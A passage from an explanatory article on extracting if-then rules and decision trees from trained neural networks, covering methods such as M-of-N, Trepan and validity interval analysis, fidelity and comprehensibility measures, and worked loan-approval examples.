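# Rule Extraction from Trained Neural Networks: The Case for Comprehensible Rules and Its Critics

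## What rule extraction is and why it was wanted

Rule extraction is a set of machine-learning techniques for producing a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes. The description is usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, a flowchart of tests in which each path from top to bottom reads as a rule. Sometimes it is a state machine, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Such a program can sort loan applicants or medical cases accurately without producing a reason that a person could check, and rule extraction grew out of attempts to supply one.

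Work on rule extraction began in the late 1980s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on networks in which signals run one way, from input to output. They found that activity surged in the 1990s, declined, and revived in recent years as interest in interpreting networks returned. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed work on symbolic explanation for deep networks up to June 2025, and still treat extraction as a separate branch.

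### From weights to rules

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the bias. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes the sum for unit $i$ as

$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i$$

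where $a_j$ is the value arriving from unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on that connection and $\theta_i$ is the bias. In the simplest kind of unit a threshold turns the sum into an answer: the output is 1 if the sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a single unit that decides on loans might have three yes/no inputs, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A steady job has weight +4, owning a home has weight +3, and a past default has weight −6. The bias is −2, and the unit approves the loan when the sum of the weighted inputs and the bias is above 0. There are eight possible kinds of applicant.

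| Steady job | Owns home | Past default | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −2 | decline |
| yes | no | no | 4 − 2 = 2 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 3 − 2 = 1 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | approve |
| no | no | yes | −6 − 2 = −8 | decline |
| yes | no | yes | 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 | decline |
| no | yes | yes | 3 − 6 − 2 = −5 | decline |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1 | decline |

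An if-then rule has an "if" part, made up of one or more conditions called antecedents, and a "then" part, which gives the answer when all the antecedents hold. Each "approve" row in the table is already a rule with three antecedents. But the row for a job without a home and the row for a job with a home differ only in the home, and the decision is the same in both, so for applicants with a job and no default the home makes no difference and that antecedent can go. The same step removes the job from the rules for homeowners. Two rules remain:

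- IF steady job AND no past default THEN approve.
- IF owns home AND no past default THEN approve.

Every other applicant is refused. An applicant with a job, a home and a clean record satisfies both rules, but this causes no conflict because both give the same answer.

One can check these rules without the table, which matters for larger units. If an applicant has a job and no default, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 before the home is counted. The home can add only 0 or 3, so the sum stays above 0 and the rule is valid. The rule is also as general as possible, because removing either antecedent would make it invalid. Without the antecedent about default, it would cover an applicant with a job, a default and no home, whose sum is −4. Without the antecedent about the job, it would cover an applicant with no job, no default and no home, whose sum is −2. Craven applies the same two tests to a unit with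 five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The unit has 32 possible input combinations, and three rules with three antecedents each cover all those for which its output is 1.

The two rules preserve every decision the network makes, but not the margins or the exact weights behind them. An applicant with a job and a home clears the threshold by 5 and a homeowner without a job clears it by 1, but the rules approve both. The weight on a past default could be −5 or −500 without changing the rules. Most networks replace the hard threshold with a smooth function that outputs a number between 0 and 1. With the common logistic function, the homeowner would get about 0.73 and the applicant with both advantages about 0.99. If the lender approves anyone above 0.5, the rules are still the same.

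None of this is necessary with three weights, because a patient reader could work out the unit's behaviour from the numbers. Even here, the +3 for owning a home is a poor guide to its effect, since owning a home changes the decision only for applicants with no default and no job. Real networks are full of this sort of dependence. Craven, writing when a typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases, gives their number as one obstacle to understanding; the largest networks now have many billions. The other obstacle is the hidden units, which stand between input and output and combine several inputs into intermediate quantities. Owning a home might raise one hidden unit's output and lower another's, so its effect on the final answer depends on everything else about the applicant. Hidden units also don't usually correspond to concepts a banker could name. A meaningful feature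 such as "financially stable" may exist only as a pattern across many units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

Craven points out that, in principle, a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and outputs, because the number of possible inputs is finite. But three yes/no inputs give eight cases and thirty give more than a billion, so a method that lists every case soon becomes impractical. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that continuous inputs, such as income, usually have to be divided into ranges before most methods can handle them.

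### Gallant's expert systems and Craven's definition

The first people to want such rules were builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. A conventional expert system contains hundreds of rules that its builders write down after long interviews with the specialist. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, describes this as the hardest and most expensive part of the job and proposes that a network learn the knowledge from examples instead. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network research.) Gallant's system, MACIE, stores the network as a table of whole numbers. It justifies its conclusions to the user with if-then rules, although, as Gallant notes, its knowledge base contains no rules.

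Gallant's demonstration uses an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. Eight unreliable gauges feed a network that must choose among eight faults and "all systems operating correctly". The trained network scored about 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, against 513 for always giving the most common answer. It also learned to diagnose a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other gauges fit the pattern. This diagnosis may well be correct, since one hydrogen gauge is wrong 15 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, but an operator who sees two normal readings will want to know why the network reported a hydrogen fault.

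MACIE finds reasons for its conclusions by much the same bounding argument as the one for the loan unit. In a small example with three possible conclusions, one leads another by 7 points while two readings are missing. Those readings could change the gap by at most 2, so the system can rule out the trailing conclusion whatever they turn out to be. The known facts are therefore sufficient, and a list of facts sufficient for a conclusion is what belongs in the "if" part of a rule.

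Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) treats Gallant's routine as the origin of the field, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988, the year of Gallant's journal article on connectionist expert systems. The routine handled simple networks and was meant to justify conclusions to a user during a consultation. Within a few years, researchers wanted to describe the whole network. The definition in Craven's thesis suits this later work. Given a trained network and its training data, the task is to produce a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

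Craven's definition requires the result to be comprehensible, so a perfect translation that nobody can follow is a failed extraction. The broader definition, a symbolic description of what the network computes, does not require this. Much of the later disagreement about the value of extracted rules comes from this difference.

Anyone who wants readable rules could train rules or a decision tree directly on the data, without a network. Craven defends extraction by arguing that learning methods differ in the patterns they pick up easily, and that on some problems networks predict better than the usual rule learners. For those problems, extraction can keep some of the network's advantage in a readable form. This argument doesn't apply to problems where networks have no such advantage.

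### What the rules were for

The demand for readable results is older than rule extraction. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" for programs that generalise from examples. In the wording that Craven quotes, their results should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce". Each component should make sense as a single chunk of information, "directly interpretable in natural language". The two loan rules would meet this standard because a bank clerk could have written them, but the table of weights would not, however well it predicted. The postulate is a starting assumption, and it leaves open what anyone gains from meeting it.

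Craven gives five reasons for wanting learned models that people can understand. The first is validation, since people often want to know how a system in a position of trust, such as one for medical diagnosis, reaches its decisions before they rely on it. The second is discovery. A network may have found a relationship in the data that no scientist had noticed, but scientists cannot use it if they cannot identify it in the weights. The third is explanation, which for Craven means showing why a particular patient or applicant got a particular answer, without needing a complete account of the model. Fourth, an understandable model may improve accuracy, because an analyst who sees what it relies on can devise better inputs for the next one. The fifth is refinement. Some systems start from an incomplete theory written by experts and use training to correct it, and the experts then need to see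 the corrections in a form they can follow.

All five, as Craven states them, end with a person reading something. Craven then describes a different merit, which the thesis calls flexibility. Rules are declarative, so different programs can use them for different purposes, whereas a network's weights are of little use outside the network. Part of a rule set might serve as a starting point for learning a related task. Craven mentions a calendar-management system whose designers chose a rule-like form so that they could assess each rule separately and replace outdated ones. A program could also translate rules into a standard query language and run them against a large database without anyone reading them. Craven adds that some of the thesis's algorithms also suit extraction for flexibility, but the thesis is mainly about understanding.

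Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) give the best-known list of motives in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, which opens with a warning that networks may never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Diederich (2008) restates the list for another type of opaque classifier in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. The main motive is explanation to users, closely followed by transparency, which means that people can inspect a system's internal states and interpret them unambiguously, and so look for regions where it is likely to go wrong. Diederich calls this mandatory if networks are to gain acceptance in safety-critical work such as air traffic control, power stations and surgery. The other motives are software verification, anticipating failures on new cases, scientific discovery, and acquiring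 knowledge for expert systems, which was Gallant's original problem. This early list does not include legal duties to give reasons, which are now a common argument for extraction.

Most of these motives apply only if someone reads the rules. An explanation needs a reader, and in Diederich's account an experienced user anticipates failures by looking over the rules and spotting where they will break down. Knowledge acquisition does not need a reader, because an expert system can run on imported rules that nobody has read, although its users may want explanations later. Verification, which means showing that software meets its specification, does not obviously need a reader either. Suppose that the bank's policy forbids loans to anyone with a past default. A short program can check that "no past default" appears in both loan rules, or in each of two million rules, and report that the policy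 holds.

Diederich puts extraction methods "about half-way to software verification", because they yield something to compare with the specification but do not prove that the network behaves as specified. This lack of proof is a serious limitation. The check on the loan rules carries over to the loan unit because the two agree on all eight cases. If a rule set matched its network on only 95 per cent of cases, the network could approve a forbidden loan in one of the other 5 per cent, and checking the rules would not find it.

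Expert systems had long offered users a trace of the rules behind each conclusion, but a trace through a badly organised rule base, with perhaps hundreds of conditions in each rule, explained very little. Rule extraction tends to produce large rule sets with many antecedents. Diederich, a co-author of the original list, concludes that these "offer limited or no explanation capability", even though explanation is the main motive for the field.

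### Four measures of a rule set

Andrews and colleagues also proposed the four criteria by which most researchers have judged extracted rules since: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rule set gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. Zhou writes them as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

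$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

Here $X$ is a set of test cases, $f_R(x)$ is the rules' answer for case $x$, $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer, and $h(x)$ is the correct answer. The formulas differ only in what the rules have to match.

The two loan rules agree with the unit on all eight kinds of applicant, so their fidelity is 100 per cent. Suppose we keep only the first rule, which approves applicants with a steady job and no default. This rule disagrees with the unit on one kind of applicant, the homeowner with no job and no default. If all eight kinds are equally common, its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. If only one applicant in a hundred is of that kind, its fidelity is 99 per cent. Fidelity therefore depends on the test cases as well as the rules, and rules with high fidelity can still disagree with the unit on every member of a small group.

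The less faithful rule set can be the more accurate one. Suppose that jobless homeowners in fact fail to repay, and that the unit is right about everyone else. If the eight kinds are equally common, the shortened rule set is 100 per cent accurate, while the faithful one is only 87.5 per cent accurate because it reproduces the unit's mistake. Because fidelity and accuracy can conflict in this way, Zhou argues that evaluators should drop one of them, depending on their purpose.

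Training usually starts from random weights, so two training sessions on the same data can produce different networks. Rule extraction is consistent if the rule sets from different sessions classify new cases the same way, even if the rules themselves differ.

The standard measure of comprehensibility is size, meaning the number of rules and the number of antecedents in each. The loan rule set has two rules with two antecedents apiece. A program can conveniently do the counting, so the one criterion about human understanding is normally measured without involving people. Fidelity, accuracy and consistency can also be measured without them. A rule set with a hundred thousand rules could score perfectly on those three criteria, and a computer could search it, compare it with a policy or turn it into database queries, but no person could get through it in a month. It would be a failure by Craven's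 definition, and Diederich would deny that it explained anything. Does a rule set have to be comprehensible to be worth having?

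## How rules are extracted from a network

Most people who designed extraction methods assumed that the extracted rules should be readable, and several steps in their algorithms exist only to keep the rules short enough to read. Each of those steps discards some information about the network.

The methods fall into two main kinds. A decompositional method extracts rules from individual units and their weights, then combines these into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use a third label, "eclectic", for methods that examine the inside of the network but produce rules linking its inputs directly to its outputs.

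### Reading the weights: the M-of-N method

The obvious way to extract rules from a unit, as in the loan example in the previous section, is to search for combinations of inputs that determine its output whatever the other inputs are. The number of combinations makes this difficult. For *n* yes/no inputs, Craven counts 3ⁿ possible rules, since each input can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's activation, which reduces the count to 2ⁿ, the same as the number of possible inputs. Early programs therefore limited the length of their rules, but the output could still be long. A program by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

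Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of the rules found in this way follow the same pattern. Suppose inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights, E has a negative weight of the same size, and any three favourable inputs are enough to activate the unit. The search returns four rules, one for each way of choosing three conditions from B, C, D and not-E. The single rule "if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}" can replace them. This is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions, and a 3-of-7 rule replaces 35 ordinary rules.

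Their method, also called M-of-N, searches for such patterns directly. Suppose a larger loan unit has seven yes/no inputs and a bias of −11. Three of the inputs are strong facts (a steady job, a home and savings), with weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.1. The other four are minor facts, such as having a landline, with weights of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2.

The first step groups similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until all groups are at least 0.25 apart, which here leaves the strong facts in one group and the minor facts in the other. The second step replaces each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1. A job had counted for slightly more than a home, and averaging removes that difference without changing any of this unit's decisions. If the bias were −12.15, however, a job and a home would be enough for a loan (12.2) but a home and savings would not (12.1), and averaging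 would erase that distinction.

The third step drops groups that cannot change the decision. One strong fact and all four minor facts add up to 10.5, which is short of 11, while two strong facts reach 12.2. The minor facts therefore never change the decision and can be dropped. Towell and Shavlik also use a looser test, in which the program runs the training examples through the network with a group's contribution set to zero and drops the group if no answer changes. This test can remove facts that do affect the decision. With a bias of −10, the unit would approve an applicant who had one strong fact and all four minor ones. If the training data included no such applicant, the program would drop the minor facts, and the finished rule would reject applicants whom the network accepts. Only 3 of the 128 possible combinations are of this kind, so the error would barely lower a fidelity score.

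Because these changes can shift a unit's behaviour, the fourth step retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed. It also makes the output function steeper, so every unit is close to fully on or off. This removes any information the network carried in intermediate values, such as how borderline a case was.

The fifth step writes one rule for each unit. With the original bias, the rule is to approve if 6.1 times the number of strong facts exceeds 11. The sixth step removes the arithmetic where it can:

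- IF at least 2 of {steady job, owns home, savings} THEN approve.

This rule agrees with the original unit on all 128 combinations. Not every unit reduces to one simple rule. Towell and Shavlik give a rule with a threshold of 10, four conditions with weight 5.1 and three with weight 3.5. It becomes three rules, each requiring a different combination: two conditions from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If removing the arithmetic would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weights.

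### Why the method needs prior rules

The M-of-N method works well only if the weights fall into groups and the hidden units stand for recognizable concepts, since a rule about "hidden unit 7" is of little help to a reader. Towell and Shavlik designed the method for knowledge-based networks. Their program KBANN turns a set of rules from experts or textbooks into a network with a unit for each concept in the rules. It gives heavy weights to the links specified by the rules and adds light links elsewhere so that training can pick up anything missing from the rules. The weights therefore start in groups, and each concept's unit has a name. Towell and Shavlik assume that the names still fit after training. This was usually true in the networks they examined, but they list large shifts in meaning as a limitation.

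Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks by adding a penalty during training that pulls the weights into clusters. This doesn't help someone who already has a trained network. Craven also objects that special training of this kind may change which patterns a network learns easily, when the network was chosen because it learned the right ones.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in DNA analysis. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, from 106 examples. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein, from 1,000 examples. The initial promoter rules, taken from the biological literature, recognised none of the promoters. After training and extraction, the M-of-N rules for promoters were about as accurate as the networks, and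 significantly more accurate than rules that other programs had learned or revised without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were no better than rules from C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees from data.

The M-of-N rules were also much shorter than those from a plain search, which produced 322 less accurate promoter rules with 1,582 antecedents. The M-of-N rule set that Towell and Shavlik print for promoters has nine rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 links. They call these rules "somewhat murky", which seems fair, since five of the nine still contain numerical weights. A biologist could still learn from them that the trained network had learned to ignore one group of the original rules, which concerned the twist of the DNA helix.

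On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. For splice junctions, agreement was 95 per cent when the network was right but only 31 per cent when it was wrong. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes weak links that fit chance patterns in the training data, which would explain why the rules sometimes do better than the network on new cases. This helps if the aim is a good classifier, but someone studying the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them.

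### Learning from the network's answers: Trepan

A network with no named units needs a different approach. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents Trepan, an algorithm that ignores the weights and builds a decision tree by using the network as an oracle, which means it can submit any number of inputs and get back the network's classification of each. Trepan first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's classifications. Because it uses nothing else from the network, Trepan can describe any model that sorts inputs into classes.

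An ordinary tree-learning program picks a test, divides the training examples according to the result, and repeats this on each part. The parts soon become small, so the program chooses the lower tests from only a few examples. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs and using the network to label them. In the thesis experiments, Craven required at least 10,000 inputs, real or generated, before Trepan chose a test or labelled a leaf, the end point of a branch.

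The generated inputs should resemble real ones, or the tree will use its limited size on cases that never occur. Trepan records how often each value of each feature appears in the training data and draws values at those frequencies, subject to the tests higher up the branch. But it draws each feature separately, so it can generate many twenty-year-old homeowners even if most homeowners in the data are over forty. Trepan reduces this problem by recalculating the frequencies lower in the tree when the examples there differ enough from those higher up, but it still loses most links between features.

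To choose a test, Trepan measures how mixed the network's answers are before and after the split. For a set of inputs $S$, the measure is

$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of inputs that the network puts in class $j$. It is 0 when all the answers are the same, and 1 when two answers are equally common. The best test is the one that reduces this number most, on average, across the branches it creates.

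The original loan unit, for example, approves three of the eight kinds of applicant and declines five, so the measure starts at 0.95. Splitting on a past default puts four declined kinds on one side, and three approved kinds and one declined kind on the other. This reduces the average by 0.55, while splitting on a steady job or on owning a home reduces it by only 0.05. The tree therefore tests for a past default first and declines anyone who has one.

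Trepan then searches for a better M-of-N version of each test. It adds a condition, either leaving M unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps the change if the split improves significantly. Among applicants with no default, the test "steady job" becomes "at least 1 of {steady job, owns home}", which separates the remaining answers completely. The finished tree matches the unit exactly with two tests, while a tree restricted to one feature per test would need three.

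Real networks rarely allow such a clean result, so the order of growth matters. Trepan always expands the point in the tree, or node, with the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node $N$, and fidelity is measured on those inputs only. Consider a node that 40 per cent of inputs reach, with 95 per cent fidelity, and another that 2 per cent reach, with 60 per cent fidelity. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.008, so Trepan works on the first. If the tree reaches its size limit soon afterwards, it will go on giving the wrong account of the network for two in five of the people in the smaller group.

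Trepan stops growing the tree at a node when there is enough evidence that nearly all inputs there get the same answer. Being 99 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent do requires about 103 answers, all identical. The user also sets a maximum number of tests for the whole tree, which Craven put at 31 in most of the thesis experiments. This limit is Trepan's most explicit trade of fidelity for readability, because the user chooses it. Trepan selects the tree with the highest fidelity on held-out examples from the sequence grown up to that limit. It then removes any test whose branches all end in the same answer, which does not change the tree's output.

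### How well Trepan's trees did

Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks: finding DNA that codes for proteins, diagnosing heart disease, predicting stress in the pronunciation of English words, recognising promoters, diagnosing faults on telephone lines, and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. The telephone models were ensembles of twenty networks each, with an average of nearly 11,000 weights and biases in total. For comparison, Craven trained trees directly on the data, using C4.5 and an improved version of ID2-of-3, a program that builds trees with M-of-N tests. The figures are percentages on test cases.

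| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 96.0 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 89.3 |
| Party from votes | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

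Trepan's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every task except word stress, where ID2-of-3+ did better. The advantage over both was statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. This result may not hold in general, because Craven chose tasks on which networks did better than trees. How accurate the trees are is also a separate question from how well they describe the network.

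The next table gives the average number of tests in each tree, followed by the number of features mentioned in those tests. The two differ when a tree uses M-of-N tests, because one test can list many features.

| Task | Trepan | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 9.0 / 70.5 | 153.3 / 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 |
| Heart disease | 10.7 / 24.4 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 |
| Word stress | 26.2 / 68.8 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 |
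| Promoters | 11.7 / 105.5 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Telephone faults | 9.5 / 26.3 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 |
| Party from votes | 11.5 / 29.7 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 |

Craven concludes that the extracted trees are generally as comprehensible as the others. That is reasonable if we count tests, but Trepan's trees compare less well if we count features. On half of the tasks they mention more features than C4.5's trees, and on promoters they mention fifteen times as many, with about nine features in the average test. Craven attributes the promoter result to the networks giving substantial weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence. A small tree represents such a function poorly, and the promoter trees also had the lowest fidelity of the six tasks.

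Craven then tried Trepan on two networks that other researchers had built for their own purposes. One predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. The network was right on 61.6 per cent of 216 test days, Trepan's tree on 60.6 per cent and C4.5's on 52.8 per cent. With so few days, none of these differences was significant at the usual level. Trepan's tree had 5 tests and C4.5's had 103. The fidelity of Trepan's tree was only about 80 per cent, yet simulated trading on its predictions produced nearly the same profits and losses as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that the network often predicted a change close to zero, and the tree mostly disagreed with it on those days.

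The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a lift should stop at a floor or carry on. A tree with four tests chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, depending on the traffic pattern. Here too, the disagreements clustered where the network rated the two actions almost equally. A fidelity score can therefore exaggerate a tree's faults as well as hide them, because it counts all errors the same, though an error about a near-tie usually matters less than one about a clear decision.

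Craven also removed parts of Trepan one at a time to see which mattered. Drawing generated inputs evenly from all possible inputs, instead of at realistic frequencies, made fidelity considerably worse on three tasks. Using no generated inputs also lowered fidelity on three tasks, but on telephone faults it raised fidelity from 89.3 per cent to over 95. The features in that task depend heavily on one another, and Trepan had been drawing them separately, so it was probably learning from many telephone faults that could not occur. Growing the tree in order of expected gain, using the formula above, made little difference to fidelity on any of the six tasks. Its main benefit was finer control over tree size.

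### Proving that a rule holds

Trepan's trees come with a fidelity score but no guarantee that they agree with the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method, validity interval analysis, that provides such a guarantee without assuming that any individual hidden unit has a meaning. The method gives each unit in the network an interval within which its output must lie, then checks whether all the intervals can hold at once.

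To test a rule, the program assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. For example, the first loan rule approves anyone with a steady job and no past default. The program fixes those two inputs, lets home ownership take any value from 0 to 1, and assumes that the unit declines the applicant, which means the sum is at most 0. But the earlier check showed that the sum for such an applicant is at least 2, so the rule holds. In a network with hidden layers, the program passes these limits forwards and backwards between layers, tightening them each time with linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints.

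This method checks a rule that somebody has already proposed. To find new rules, Thrun starts with a rule that covers only a single input, then widens the range of each feature step by step as long as the wider rule can still be proved.

The method is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some true rules, although it never accepts a false one. It rejects true rules because it analyses one layer at a time, and so can allow for combinations of hidden-unit outputs that no real input would produce. The search is also slow. The larger problem is the number of rules, as Thrun's experiment with a network that modelled a five-jointed robot arm mounted on a table shows. The rules had to describe which joint positions were safe and which would drive the tip of the arm into the table.

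Some of the rules were very general. One classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint was at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, regardless of the other joints, and it covered 17.1 per cent of all possible positions. But the first ten rules together covered only 30.2 per cent on average, the first hundred 47.8, the first thousand 61.6 and the first ten thousand 84.4. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, while each rule describes a box with straight sides, so the program needs ever smaller boxes to fill the space near the boundary, and no finite number would fill it completely. Later methods that convert certain networks exactly into rules or trees have size problems of their own.

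Thrun doubted that any technique would turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". The ten thousand rules for the robot arm support his doubt. Still, each rule has been proven to hold for the network, and a program could check whether any of them covers a planned movement.

### Evolving small rule sets

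Recent work on extraction still aims at short rule sets. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a pedagogical method that evolves rules to imitate a network. It starts with 100 rule sets and scores each one by how often it gives the same answer as the network. It then combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 200 generations. An unrelated method from the 1990s, also called NeuroRule, was decompositional and simplified the network during training.

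Each rule has one or more antecedents, a class, and a number for its strength. An antecedent can, for example, compare a feature with a threshold or with another feature. When several rules apply to a case, the program adds up the strengths for each class and picks the class with the highest total. A default rule covers every case that no other rule does. These rules are less simple than the loan rules, because a reader cannot be sure of the outcome from one rule alone.

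When the process maximised only agreement, it produced rule sets with between 39 and 197 antecedents on average. Kodavanti and colleagues therefore added a second goal, to use as few antecedents as possible. The program discards a rule set only if another does at least as well on both goals and better on one, so it keeps a range of compromises between them. Their results use the most accurate remaining rule set from each run.

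They tested the method on three medical datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. To test the models on unusual patients, they trained on cases with mid-range values and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. The table gives the results averaged over ten runs, with the middle 80 per cent of the data used for training. NeuroRule's accuracy figures are for the version with both goals.

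| Dataset | Network / NeuroRule accuracy, middle cases (%) | Network / NeuroRule accuracy, extreme cases (%) | Antecedents, one goal / both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0 / 94.7 | 75.9 / 92.5 | 38.6 / 1.5 |
| Heart disease | 88.8 / 89.3 | 77.7 / 84.8 | 132.4 / 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.9 / 72.4 | 69.2 / 69.8 | 102.9 / 5.8 |

The large reduction in size lowered accuracy little or not at all. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that short rule sets capture general principles, which would explain why the rules performed better than the networks on extreme cases. In one test, however, the breast-cancer network trained on the middle 95 per cent of the data scored 98.7 per cent on extreme cases, while the rules scored 93.0 per cent.

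These rule sets are harder to assess as descriptions of the networks, because the paper reports their accuracy on the test cases but not their fidelity. The accuracy figures do set some limits on fidelity. The breast-cancer network classified every middle case correctly, so the rules' accuracy there, 94.7 per cent, is also their fidelity. On the extreme cases the rules were 16.6 percentage points more accurate than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 16.6 per cent of those cases. The rules are therefore a poor guide to what the network would do with an unusual patient, which is unsurprising given that they have only one or two antecedents on average.

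The gain over rules evolved without a network is also modest. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rule sets directly from the data with EVOTER, the system on which NeuroRule is built. With both goals in place, the extracted rule sets were smaller in six of the nine combinations of dataset and training range. The directly evolved sets were more accurate on middle cases in five combinations and on extreme cases in five, mostly by small margins.

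One experiment covers the case where the network is available but the original training data is not. The program generated random inputs within the range of each feature and labelled them with the network. In all nine combinations, the resulting rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate on middle cases than rules evolved only to agree with the network on real inputs. This fits what Craven found with evenly drawn inputs thirty years earlier. A rule set that has to match the network everywhere has less capacity left for the cases that actually arise.

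### Deeper networks

The two hidden layers in the 2026 experiments are typical of the field. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct extraction methods for feedforward networks, and report that researchers proposed most of them for networks with no more than three hidden layers. (For recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, researchers often extract state machines instead.)

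Decompositional methods have particular trouble with deep networks because they must describe every layer and then substitute one layer's rules into the next. DeepRED, for example, fits decision trees to the units of each layer and merges the results, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Pedagogical methods need only the network's outputs, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider these methods the most suitable for deep networks. They add that the resulting rules are approximations and may describe the network's behavior incompletely or inaccurately.

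## What makes a rule set comprehensible, and how it is measured

Anyone can count the rules and antecedents in a rule set, but this usual measure of comprehensibility depends heavily on the form of the rules. The loan rule set from the first section has two rules and four antecedents in all. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time can give the same answers for all eight kinds of applicant, and its four branches read as these rules:

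- IF past default THEN decline.
- IF no past default AND steady job THEN approve.
- IF no past default AND no steady job AND owns home THEN approve.
- IF no past default AND no steady job AND does not own home THEN decline.

This version has four rules and nine antecedents, so by the usual measure it is about half as comprehensible. But a refused applicant matches one of its rules and can read the reason there, whereas under the two approval rules the same applicant matches no rule and has to work out which antecedents failed.

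Further rewriting changes the count again. All the versions below make the same decisions, and an applicant whom no rule covers gets a refusal.

| Version | Rules | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| The four branches of the tree | 4 | 9 |
| The two approval rules | 2 | 4 |
| An ordered list: decline after a past default; otherwise approve with a steady job; otherwise approve with a home | 3 | 3 |
| An M-of-N version: approve if no past default AND at least 1 of {steady job, owns home} | 1 | 2 |
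| A weighted sum: approve if 4 × job + 3 × home − 6 × default > 2 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum is the original unit with the bias moved to the other side of the inequality. It gets the best possible score, even though extraction is supposed to make that unit readable. Some extraction methods produce antecedents of this kind. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turn networks into trees whose tests combine several features, and they measure the size of the result by the number of rules and the number of constraints in each rule. Such counts can compare rule sets of the same form, but they mean little when the forms differ.

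### How people use rules, trees and tables

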